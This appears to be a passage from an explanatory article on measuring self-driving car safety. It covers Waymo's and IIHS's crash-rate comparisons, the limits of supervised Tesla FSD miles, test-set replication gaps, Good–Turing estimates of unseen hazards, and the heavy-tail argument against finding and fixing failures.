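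Bishop and colleagues turn this into a rule for self-driving fleets. The operator chooses an acceptable probability of an accident, and the calculation gives a "confidence horizon", the distance the fleet can drive before the risk exceeds that probability. Safe driving extends the horizon. A growing fleet covers the permitted distance sooner, so the operator can control the risk by limiting how fast the fleet grows.

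Without a justified prior, adding mileage in small steps still leaves a large total risk. Under Littlewood and Strigini's assumption of ignorance, a fleet with a clean record has an even chance of doubling its total mileage without a failure, and a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so ten times in a row. If each step adds only 10% to the total, the chance of completing a step without a failure is 91%, but a doubling takes seven or eight steps, so the chance of completing the doubling is still about one half. Small steps allow the operator to stop after the first accident, but they don't make that accident less likely over a given distance unless the operator finds and fixes problems along the way.

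In a 2022 talk, *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, Koopman argued that bootstrapping from test miles exposes other road users to undue risk, and that phased releases of software updates have the same problem. In his slides for *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he wrote that testing without a safety driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping will not fix that. He proposed bootstrapping on the safety case instead, so that a fleet would expand because the argument for its safety had become stronger, not simply because nothing had gone wrong so far.

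Bloomfield and Rushby agree that miles alone cannot justify the first step. They defend bootstrapping only where it rests on justified prior confidence, and say that Koopman accepts it on that condition. This is hard to reconcile with his 2022 talk, in which he also rejected bootstrapping from "probably perfect" arguments. Those arguments sound very similar to claiming a high θ. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that the estimated risk is higher for early users than for later ones, but argue that this is ethically sound if the risk is tolerable from the start and operating experience then reduces it further.

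Whether the early risk is tolerable depends on how dangerous the system could be if the prior assessment is wrong. Strigini (2025) illustrated this with a calculation in a workshop talk. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system's chance of an accident is one in 10 million per mission, but in the remaining 10% of cases it could be one in 100. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000, and almost all of it comes from that 10%. Engineers can reduce this figure before deployment by supporting a weaker backup claim, for example that the chance is no worse than one in 10,000 even if the main argument fails. For a conventional program, that support can come from facts that the safety analysis has already established. Developers of a learned perception system would need to show a limit on how often it misses people even if their main argument for it is wrong.

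## Checking what a record of miles covers

A developer who cites a record of miles is usually claiming that the car on sale today will injure fewer people than human drivers would on the streets where it will drive next year. The record supports this claim only if the miles come from the same software, used in the same mix of situations and within the same ODD. The car must also have driven on real roads without a supervisor, the developer must have counted every failure, and the human drivers in the comparison must be a fair match.

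Waymo's record is the best one to check because the company publishes both its crashes and its mileage. According to its safety data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. Its figures imply about 183 injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,024, and 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. If chance in Waymo's crash counts is the only source of error, the 95% intervals for the two reductions are roughly 79% to 85% and 85% to 99%.

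The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police (interval 60% to 75%) and 81% fewer crashes with injuries (interval 68% to 89%).

### Software versions

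A record's dates usually show whether it mixes software versions. If the miles were driven over several years and the developer doesn't separate them by release, the total covers a series of related programs, and the current one may have driven only a small share of the miles.

Waymo's page pools miles from different releases. The company defends this by saying that recent miles make up most of the total, that dividing them by release would weaken the statistics, and that researchers routinely pool different manufacturers' versions of technologies such as automatic emergency braking. But the pooled statistics measure how Waymo's cars have affected safety so far. Waymo says it relies on its safety case, not these statistics, to decide whether a new release is ready.

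Outsiders can isolate the newer miles by subtracting the totals in an earlier edition of Waymo's page from the current ones. The earlier edition, which covered about 170 million miles, reported 544 fewer injury crashes than expected for human drivers, which implies about 122 crashes against an expected 666. In the roughly 100 million miles since then, there were about 61 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 358. That is 83% fewer (interval 78% to 87%), so there is no sign that the record has worsened. The subtraction is only approximate, because Waymo sometimes revises its methods between editions.

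The early record could not have given this reassurance. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles. That rate is based on about three crashes, which are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.09 to 1.2, so the higher rate of 0.67 over the whole record to date does not show a deterioration.

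A single release is still hard to judge. Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week in its post on the 170-million-mile update. If the software changed weekly, as Koopman supposed, a version as bad as the average human driver would cause about 15 injury crashes in its week instead of the usual 3, and engineers would notice. A version twice as dangerous as Waymo's norm would cause five or six. An alarm set at seven crashes would catch that version only about 30% of the time, and would go off by mistake in about 2% of ordinary weeks. Even human drivers would have fewer than one serious-injury crash in 4 million miles, so a week of driving provides almost no evidence about a release's serious-injury rate.

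### Streets, hours and weather

Even within one ODD, a fleet may drive in an unrepresentative mix of situations. This shows when the record's shares of miles by street, speed or hour differ from those in the developer's intended use, or when reweighting the miles changes the result.

Waymo's passengers often travel in dense districts, where human drivers also crash more, so the company weights the human crash rate by the areas in which its cars drive. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo doesn't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data come as annual averages. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crashes and human drivers' crashes happened in different conditions. Nearly half of Waymo's happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, against 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and 41% happened in the dark, against 27%. Nobody has the mileage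 driven in each of these conditions, so the percentages don't show whether Waymo had easier driving overall.

The mix of cities matters less. Waymo's miles and the human miles in the IIHS study were spread differently over the four cities. Weighting the human crash rate by Waymo's mix of cities lowers it from 4.06 to about 3.8 reported crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage shrinks only from 68% to 67%.

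A total can also hide an increase in one kind of crash. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found no statistically significant increase in any of 11 crash types over 56.7 million miles. For cyclists, Teoh and colleagues found a rate 19% above the human one, but it came from three crashes and its interval ran from 62% lower to more than three times higher. Waymo's larger record now has 9 crashes with injured cyclists, where Waymo would expect 65 from human drivers, and 7 with injured pedestrians, where it would expect 93. The pedestrian figure, with an interval of about 84% to 97% fewer crashes, is probably the most relevant in the record to concerns about a detector that misses people.

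The record also includes few or no miles in some conditions. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company says its mileage is still limited, and the cities it covers have no appreciable snowfall. In release notes for an earlier edition, Waymo (2025) kept Atlanta and Mountain View out of the pooled comparison because its cars had driven too little there. This is good practice, and the same caution applies to the company's expansion. Its cars already drive in Dallas, which is not one of the five areas, and its newest taxi has better equipment for snowy roads (Los Angeles Times, *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes*, 2026). The 271 million miles give some grounds for optimism about Dallas, but they contain no direct evidence about snow, which can hide lane markings and cover sensors.

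### Human help and simulated miles

The next check is that the record excludes miles driven with a person ready to brake or steer. Waymo's page includes only miles with nobody in the driver's seat, and Teoh and colleagues likewise set aside the 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes that happened under supervision.

In uncommon situations, Waymo's driverless cars can request information about their surroundings from a remote employee. The crash record therefore describes the cars together with this service. It would be less relevant if a much larger fleet shared the same number of employees, or if a developer copied the car without the service.

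The number of miles sometimes shows that most were simulated. The 100 cars in RAND's example would cover about 22 million miles a year, so if a company with a small fleet reports billions, most of them must be simulated. Waymo's 271.3 million miles were driven on roads. The company reports its simulations separately, including a reconstruction of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results provide evidence about deaths, which the road record hardly does, but they depend on the simulator's accuracy.

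### Which crashes enter the count

Companies that run driverless cars have had to report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, since 2021. Until June 2025 the rule covered any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers report far less, and NHTSA estimates that 32% of their injury crashes are never reported to the police.

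Teoh and colleagues dealt with this by reading the company's description of each crash and asking whether a reasonable person would have told the police. For Waymo's driverless cars, they answered yes for 25 crashes, maybe for 39 and no for 308. The answer to the main question depends heavily on which of these one counts:

| Waymo crashes counted | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers' reported crashes |
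|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only (25) | 0.5 | 88% fewer |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (64) | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| All reports (372) | 7.4 | 83% more |

The last row is an unfair comparison because it sets every scrape against only the human crashes that reached the police. The middle row, which the researchers chose, counts all the doubtful cases against Waymo. Some errors surely remain, since companies redact parts of the descriptions. Across all companies, 16% of the crashes the researchers coded as not reportable involved the police in some way. If the same share of Waymo's 308 belonged in the count, the reduction would fall from 68% to about 44%, which is still substantial.

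An incomplete crash record may show a sudden change in the number of crashes when a reporting rule changes, lack descriptions, or give a raw count without mileage. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025. The company was adding cars and miles at the time, so the increase alone does not mean that each mile became more dangerous. Waymo's competitors report crashes but no usable mileage. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that this makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash. Waymo's mileage figures come from the company itself, which publishes them voluntarily.

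Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when another driver swerves around it and hits a third vehicle. Police data on human drivers omit untouched vehicles too, so the comparison is even, but both counts miss some harm. No crash database records a perception failure that had no consequences, so if a car fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, the mile counts as safe.

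### Which human drivers to compare with

The IIHS study and Waymo's page seem to disagree about San Francisco because they use different benchmarks. For police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin result is based on two crashes in about 0.6 million miles, and its interval runs from 87% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly four times as many. San Francisco had 25 crashes, and the interval there runs from about 4% to 58% fewer.

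On Waymo's page, San Francisco is instead one of the company's best cities. The table compares the two sources for injury crashes.

| City | Human rate per million miles, Teoh and colleagues | Human rate per million miles, Waymo | Waymo's reduction, Teoh and colleagues | Waymo's reduction, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 | 81% | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 | 77% | 65% |
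| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 | 76% | 90% |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 | too few miles | 84% |

Waymo raises the human crash rates to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Making the same adjustment to the IIHS rates, by dividing them by 0.68, gives 1.96 for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, almost exactly Waymo's figures. San Francisco's adjusted rate is 1.87, still below Waymo's. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urbanized area, including suburbs, while Waymo used the counties it serves and gave extra weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most.

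Waymo's method seems better suited to the question, since a car in the middle of San Francisco does not face suburban risks. But its result depends on how well a model predicts the risk in each district. With the benchmark of 1.87, Waymo's current rate in the city would be about 64% below the human rate instead of 90%. Waymo's rate is lower with either benchmark, but the size of the difference is considerably less certain than the interval for chance variation suggests. Dropping the correction for unreported injuries everywhere would also reduce Waymo's overall figure from 82% to about 74%.

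Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury rate, because fewer people can get hurt in a crash. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 cars that crashed had nobody inside. If those crashes had injured people as often as the crashes of occupied cars did, the reduction in injuries would have been roughly 74% instead of 81%. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's page lists an 82% reduction in crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle. This suggests that empty seats explain only a small part of the result.

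The human average also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Leaving out the older cars seems to change the comparison little. Waymo's page describes an insurance study over 25 million miles in which its cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models. There is no equally good comparison with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues caution that beating the human average does not by itself make a car "safe".

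### Injuries settled, deaths still open

The record is convincing for injury crashes on the surface streets of these cities. Two groups using different methods both find a large reduction, and none of the corrections above comes close to removing it. This is the best evidence anyone has produced for collecting miles, and critics who say that road miles can never show anything about safety are wrong about injuries.

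A record of 271 million miles is barely long enough to start comparing death rates. At the human death rate in the RAND study, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. Waymo considers its mileage too small to publish a separate comparison for deaths, and includes them under "serious injury or worse".

The Los Angeles Times lists three fatal crashes that involved Waymo's cars: a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco that also struck an empty Waymo, a crash in Arizona in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road, and a crash in Dallas involving a pedestrian. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. The Dallas crash happened in August 2026, after the 271 million miles were driven, and outside the five areas, so only the other two can be compared with the record.

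These two are fatal crashes that involved a Waymo, whoever caused them, so they should be compared with a human rate that counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. RAND's rate divides deaths by miles, so a death in a five-vehicle collision counts once instead of five times. Comparing the two with RAND's three therefore doesn't show that Waymo is only slightly better than people. In the four areas the IIHS study covers, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times in 222 billion miles. That is about 2.2 times per 100 million miles, or six times over Waymo's distance.

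Two when six were expected is encouraging but not conclusive. A fleet no better than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time, and the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer than human drivers to about 20% more. The expected number may also be below six, because Waymo's cars seem to spend more of their time on slow streets, where crashes kill fewer people.

An assessor could instead count only the deaths that the car caused. RAND's figure of three is then a reasonable, if slightly generous, comparison, since counting each death once is roughly like assigning it to one responsible vehicle. Waymo's count would be zero, and a car that matched human drivers would also have a count of zero about 5% of the time. This method needs a fair judgement of fault in each case, and Waymo declines to publish such judgements because fault is a legal question. It also misses deaths that the car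 did not cause but that a more alert driver could have prevented. An assessor must not mix the methods by leaving out the deaths that others caused and still comparing with the six.

### Miles with a driver ready to correct

Tesla's fleet has driven more than 10 billion miles with the system Tesla sells as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. That is almost 40 times Waymo's total and would be enough for RAND's tests on deaths, except that a person was responsible for the car the whole time.

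Suppose the software makes a mistake once every 100,000 miles that would cause a crash if left uncorrected, and the driver corrects 99 out of 100 such mistakes in time. The fleet would then have one such crash every 10 million miles. Without the driver, the rate could be a hundred times higher with the same software. The crash count can't show how much of the safety comes from the software and how much from the driver, and 10 billion miles of driving would only give a more precise measurement of the two combined.

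To measure the software alone, a developer would have to publish every intervention and work out what would have happened without it. Drivers also decide when to switch the system on. They may take over before a difficult junction or in heavy rain, so the hardest miles may be missing from the record.

Supervision does not always help. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* explains that people who watch a system that usually works become less alert, a problem researchers call automation complacency. An attentive person driving without the system might have avoided some of the crashes that happened under supervision. Supervised miles are therefore also a poor guide to how safe the driver and system together will remain once drivers trust the system.

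The federal inquiry into FSD in poor visibility concerns this combination of camera system and driver. According to its closing summary, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in reduced visibility. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall. NHTSA (2026) opened this analysis to examine whether the software detects that its cameras have lost visibility and warns the driver early enough to respond. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

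So far NHTSA has stated concerns but has not found the cars defective. Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the agency's data suggest the system may fail to detect glare, dust and other airborne obstructions. Tesla began to remove radar from its cars in 2021 and introduced the detection software as part of that change. The agency has linked nine incidents to the problem, one of them fatal and two with injuries, and is examining six more. In July 2026 it was still asking Tesla for information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026).

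Judging a record of nine crashes in billions of miles requires knowing how many of those miles were driven into glare or dust, which Tesla's total does not show. A fault that appears only in certain light can stay hidden when most of the miles are driven on clear days, particularly if the driver usually brakes in time. The crash count may also be incomplete. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, the agency suspects that Tesla has under-reported such crashes.

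Tesla does not treat its supervised miles as sufficient either. Its small driverless taxi service in Austin recently moved its closing time from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. The Los Angeles Times reports that when Elon Musk was asked why it could not run later, he said the company was trying to avoid "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Tesla owners have used the system at night for years, but with someone at the wheel to watch for such hazards.

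### Test sets made by the same recipe

Developers also support their claims with accuracy on test images, and a test set can fail the same checks. Its images may come from different cities or seasons than those the car will drive in, and near-identical frames from one drive may end up in both the training and the test data. A detector may also do better on the test set than it would on new images because its developers chose it for its test score.

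Even without any such obvious fault, the score can drop on new images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers had long used to compare image classifiers. They built a new test set of 10,000 images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and period, and asked paid workers in the same way whether each one showed the intended object. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the original test set.

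Chance cannot explain the drop. For a classifier that is right 76% of the time, a random sample of 10,000 images gives a 95% interval of less than one point on either side. The results also did not fit the usual suspicion that researchers had tuned their models to the old test set over the years, because the models that scored best on the old images were also best on the new ones, with a slightly larger lead.

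Recht and colleagues suspected that the new images were a little harder. When they selected photographs that more of the workers had recognised as the intended object, most of the drop disappeared. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced much of the drop to the way the images were selected. The replication had matched old and new images by the share of workers who recognised the object. With only a few workers per image, that share is a noisy measure, so the matching let in harder images. After a correction, about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points remained unexplained.

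This makes the result less damning for the classifiers, which had not simply memorised a test, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rely on a test score. A careful team tried to reproduce the same kind of image and still changed the result by more than ten points, about eight of them through noise in a single selection step. A developer who collects street scenes makes many similar selection decisions, including which frames to discard as too blurred or ambiguous to label.

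Later models lose less accuracy on the rebuilt set, but they still lose some. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared an older network with a new one trained on images and captions from the internet. Both scored 76.2% on the original images, but on the rebuilt set the older network scored 64.3% and the newer one 70.1%. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reported about 88% on the original images and 81% on the rebuilt set for a much larger vision model. These models classify single photographs rather than detect pedestrians, so the size of the gap does not carry over to a car. But if a detector must miss a person less than once in a million encounters, a change in the test images far too small to show up in an accuracy percentage could still decide whether it meets that requirement.

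## Estimating the hazards that have not yet appeared

The same failure rate can come from a few common hazards (situations that the car handles wrongly) or from many rare ones. Imagine two worlds in which a car fails once per million miles on average. In the short-tailed world there are ten kinds of hazard, and each occurs once in 10 million miles. In the long-tailed world there are 10,000 kinds, and each occurs once in 10 billion miles. A test of 100 million miles would produce about 100 failures in either world, so a tester who only counts failures could not tell the two apart.

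Suppose the engineers then successfully fix every hazard that appeared during the test. A hazard that occurs λ times per mile has probability e^(−λT) of not appearing in T miles. In the short-tailed world, λT is 10 and this probability is about 1 in 22,000, so almost certainly no hazard remains. In the long-tailed world, λT is 0.01 and about 99% of the hazards have not appeared. The engineers have fixed only the roughly 100 hazards that did, and the car now fails once every 1.01 million miles instead of once every million.

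Koopman (2018) presented this example with numbers ten times as large in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk. Thousands of kinds of hazard are plausible because ordinary conditions multiply quickly, as Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) point out for machine learning in general in *Blind-Spot Mass*. If the weather, the lighting, the type of road user and what that person is doing each have ten variants, they make 10,000 combinations. A good car would handle most of them correctly, but it could still have many rare weaknesses.

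Real traffic probably contains hazards of many frequencies. The "mixed" column below describes a car whose failures come in equal shares from hazards that occur once in 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion miles. The table shows the share of the original risk that remains after engineers fix every hazard that has appeared.

| Miles driven | Short-tailed | Mixed | Long-tailed |
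|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 37% | 85% | 99.9% |
| 100 million | under 0.01% | 65% | 99% |
| 1 billion | practically none | 45% | 90% |
| 10 billion | practically none | 25% | 37% |

In the mixed world, every tenfold increase in mileage removes another 20 percentage points. Going from 10 million to 100 million miles takes 90 million miles of driving, and the next tenfold increase, which brings the same benefit, takes 900 million.

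### Counting the hazards seen once

The tester can tell the two worlds apart by sorting the failures by kind. In the short-tailed world, the 100 failures would fall into ten kinds, each seen about ten times. In the long-tailed world, about 99 kinds would appear exactly once, and the chance that at least one kind would repeat is only 40%.

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, turns this difference into a number:

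rate of failures from unseen hazards ≈ (kinds seen exactly once) / (miles driven)

For the long-tailed world this gives 99 in 100 million miles, or about one per million, which is correct. This works because a hazard with rate λ has a λT·e^(−λT) chance of appearing exactly once in T miles, and dividing by T leaves λ·e^(−λT), the hazard's rate multiplied by its chance of still being unseen. Summing this over all hazards gives the expected rate of failures from unseen ones. The tester doesn't need to know how many kinds of hazard exist or how rare they are.

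Allowing for chance variation, 99 hazards seen once imply an unseen rate of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 per million miles. In the short-tailed world there would almost certainly be no hazards seen exactly once, and the estimate would be zero. That estimate is too optimistic, because the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that the unseen rate is below 3 per 100 million miles, almost three times the human death rate. Even the best possible result from 100 million miles would therefore not prove a claim about deaths.

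### Conditions for the estimate

The software must stay the same during the count. If engineers fix each hazard the first time it appears, no hazard can appear twice, and the short-tailed world would also produce ten hazards seen once. The formula would then estimate the rate of unseen hazards at one per 10 million miles, when the true rate is about one per 22 billion. Few developers would leave a dangerous fault unfixed to keep the count valid, but they can keep logging encounters with a hazard after fixing it, whether or not the car still fails. They can also track how often new kinds of hazard appear. In the short-tailed world, all ten would be found after about 29 million miles on average, and no new kinds would follow, whereas in the long-tailed world a new kind would keep appearing about once per million miles.

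The miles must also be independent samples of the situations in which people will use the car. If 100 taxis pass the same confusing roadworks in one week, the log will contain one hazard many times, and the hazard will look more common than it is. Developers also distort the count when they seek out rare scenes, so Willers and colleagues warn against adding such scenes to a test set meant to measure general performance.

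Someone also has to notice the failures, including those that end harmlessly and those that do harm without a crash. Koopman and Widen (2024), for example, describe cars that stop because they cannot handle a situation safely and then get in the way of emergency vehicles. The basic formula gives a scraped bumper the same weight as failing to detect a child, but Pal and colleagues offer a version of their measure that weights each situation by its consequences.

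A developer who recalculates the estimate every week and stops testing when it looks good enough has the same problem as one who extends a RAND-style test after a death. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) solves this with an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. On records of AI coding agents, this bound was tighter than a standard Good–Turing bound that is valid for only one check. The method also covers tests that sample situations in different proportions from actual use. It was not tried on cars, where neighbouring miles resemble each other much more than separate coding tasks do.

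### Deciding what counts as one kind

The estimate depends heavily on how finely the tester sorts the failures. Pal and colleagues showed this with 1,533 short recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 categories, adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Each refinement put a larger share of the same recordings in categories with too few examples. Similarly, a tester who files every missed person under "missed pedestrian" will soon have seen every kind of hazard, while one who treats each failure as unique will count a new kind every time.

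Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the existing fixes would not have prevented it. This means counting weaknesses in the system rather than the situations that expose them. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. A child in a yellow raincoat and a road worker in a yellow vest look like two hazards, but one fix might have dealt with both. The rule is hard to apply because engineers who retrain a network often don't know which other failures they have prevented.

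*Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (Bogdoll, Breitenstein and colleagues, 2021) builds on a scheme that sorts corner cases by the level at which something is unusual.

| Level | What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Sensor values outside the expected range | Dead pixels, or glare from a low sun |
| Domain | The appearance of the whole image | Fog, or an unfamiliar location |
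| Object | An object missing from the training data | A pedestrian in a costume |
| Scene | Familiar objects in an unusual number or place | A bathtub in the middle of a lane |
| Scenario | A pattern of events over time | A pedestrian who disappears behind a turning car and then reappears |

The levels help engineers choose a response. The car can rely more on radar and lidar when there is glare, whereas a hidden pedestrian requires software that retains earlier images. But five levels are far too coarse for a Good–Turing count, since a fleet would encounter all five within days. Some hazards also fit the scheme badly. Koopman compares a person resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. Both scenes consist of familiar things in plausible places, but the car should eventually drive on past the fixed sign, while at the worker's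 sign it should wait until the worker turns it.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that such schemes collect examples which people find difficult and ignore what the network has learned. One list treats a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some cars on sale can drive themselves only in traffic jams. The researchers propose to define a corner case by the training data instead. An image x with the correct label y is a corner case if

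P(x, y) ≈ 0

where P is the distribution of the training data. A "semantic" corner case is an unfamiliar object in an otherwise familiar image, such as an aeroplane on a city street. In a "co-variate" one, the objects are familiar but the whole image has changed, for example because of snow.

Nobody can calculate this probability directly for a photograph, so Schmidt and colleagues approximate it for co-variate cases. A network turns each image into a list of numbers that summarises its content. The software then either measures how far a new image's list is from its neighbours among the training lists, or fits a smooth distribution to the training lists and checks how probable the new one is. They tested this on a network trained on clear-weather city streets. Given one clear image and one with dense artificial fog, the distribution method rated the foggy one as less familiar 98.5% of the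 time. In light fog the figure was only 68%, but light fog also reduced the network's accuracy less.

A machine can apply this definition to millions of images without a list of examples. But under it, anything that developers add to the training data stops being a corner case, as the researchers themselves state, even though the network may still get it wrong. Schmidt and colleagues also leave for later work the hazards that no single image reveals, such as a child who may run out from behind a parked car.

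Distance from earlier examples could also provide the sorting rule that Good–Turing needs. Li and colleagues mention counting a failure as new if it is not similar enough to any previous one. The tester would still have to choose a similarity threshold, and that choice could change the estimate as much as the choice between 14 and 78 categories. A developer who reports an unseen rate should therefore publish the sorting rule with it, and ideally choose the rule before the test.

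### Koopman's ceiling

Koopman concludes from the two worlds that finding and fixing failures may stop working before a car is safe enough. He made the argument in a post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), where "heavy tail" is another name for the long tail. As with the conventional programs that Littlewood and Strigini studied, engineers remove the common faults first. After that, most of the remaining risk comes from hazards that are each too rare to find at a reasonable cost, so the failure rate hardly falls.

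In the long-tailed world, halving the failure rate would take 6.9 billion miles. A fleet that covers 4 million miles a week, as Waymo's did earlier in 2026, would need about 33 years. Tesla's larger fleet has driven 10 billion miles under customers' supervision, which would expose 63% of the hazards if the cars recorded each one when the driver intervened. Cost and time therefore limit how many hazards test driving can expose. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that the car industry's standard procedure for identifying dangerous scenarios could likewise leave too many undiscovered, even if engineers fix every one they know about.

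Li and colleagues prove that the probability of an unseen failure can only fall as testing continues, and eventually approaches zero, if the system and its surroundings stay the same and the number of possible outcomes is not too large in a technical sense. They also note that nobody can say in advance how much testing is enough, because a heavier-tailed distribution could always leave that probability close to 1. On real roads, the surroundings also change, and new kinds of vehicle bring new hazards.

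The weakest assumption in the example is that each fix removes exactly one hazard. If each fix in the long-tailed world also removed 99 related hazards, the 10,000 kinds would behave like 100 groups that each occur once in 100 million miles. Fixing everything seen in 100 million miles would then leave 37% of the risk instead of 99%. Learning from examples is supposed to generalise to related hazards, and the yellow clothing example suggests that it sometimes can. But a fix can also fail to fully remove the hazard it targets. Koopman reports that retraining a network on a known problem does not always solve it, and cites press coverage of an attempt to teach Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that systems that learn the whole driving task in one piece are especially hard to correct, but he calls this speculation.

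Nobody has published the data that would show whether the weaknesses of real cars follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his 2018 slide, though he has since become more certain. Jha and colleagues stated in their 2020 slides that real-world testing reveals "large fat tails", but gave no figures. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) gives figures and reports that a power law, a curve that falls off slowly, fits the tail of risky driving behaviour in several datasets from human-driven and automated cars, including Waymo's. This suggests that extreme behaviour in traffic is more common than a bell curve would predict. However, the paper describes how risky the behaviour gets, whereas Koopman's argument depends on how many separate weaknesses a car has.

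A developer could settle much of the question with a table for a single software release that lists each kind of perception failure, the number of times it occurred, the miles driven and the rule used to sort failures into kinds. Records of why cars requested remote help would also be useful, since Koopman believes that companies now rely on remote staff to deal with unfamiliar situations. Waymo's public crash data cannot replace such a table because they group crashes by type, such as a collision with a cyclist, and two crashes of the same type may have entirely different causes.

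### Why rare events are also hard to learn

A rare hazard gives developers few chances to find it and the network few chances to learn from it. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this rarity is the real problem and that the shape of the tail is "not essential". They have a good case when it comes to training, but judging whether finding and fixing hazards will work requires knowing the shape of the tail, because failures are equally rare in both of Koopman's worlds.

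At each training step, the computer takes a batch of examples, calculates for each one which change in the weights would reduce the loss, and averages the results to get the gradient. If one image in a million shows a dangerous situation, only about one in every thousand batches of 1,000 images will contain one. From the other batches, the network learns nothing directly about danger, and differences among ordinary images shift the weights randomly.

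Liu and Feng state this as a theorem. Let p be the share of dangerous examples. Suppose that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, though their contributions vary, and that the typical size of a contribution is the same for ordinary and dangerous examples. A gradient calculated from all the examples then points in the right direction on average, but its variance is at least 1/p times what it would be with the ordinary examples left out. If p is one in a million, the network would need about a million times as many examples to get the same variance.

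This factor is derived from assumptions, not measured. Liu and Feng justify the second assumption by the random weights at the start of training, but at that stage a perception network still has much to learn from ordinary images, so the first assumption looks doubtful. They reply that the assumptions keep the mathematics simple and need not hold exactly. The general effect is still real. They report that safety-critical perception often involves more than a million ordinary examples for each critical one, while the usual methods for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one.

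As a car improves, it produces fewer dangerous events to learn from, which makes the shortage of them worse. The most important errors may also be sequences, which are much rarer than single errors. Mislabeling a pedestrian in one image usually does no harm, but doing so in ten consecutive images might.

The obvious remedy is to train on rare events more often, but developers first have to recognise them. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, an earlier version of the article, Liu and Feng (2022) add that crashes alone would not be enough. The network also needs near misses, so that it can learn how the car avoided a crash. Willers and colleagues point out that a situation that is rare for a network may look ordinary to a person, which makes it hard to select the right examples in advance.

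### Whether larger models shorten the tail

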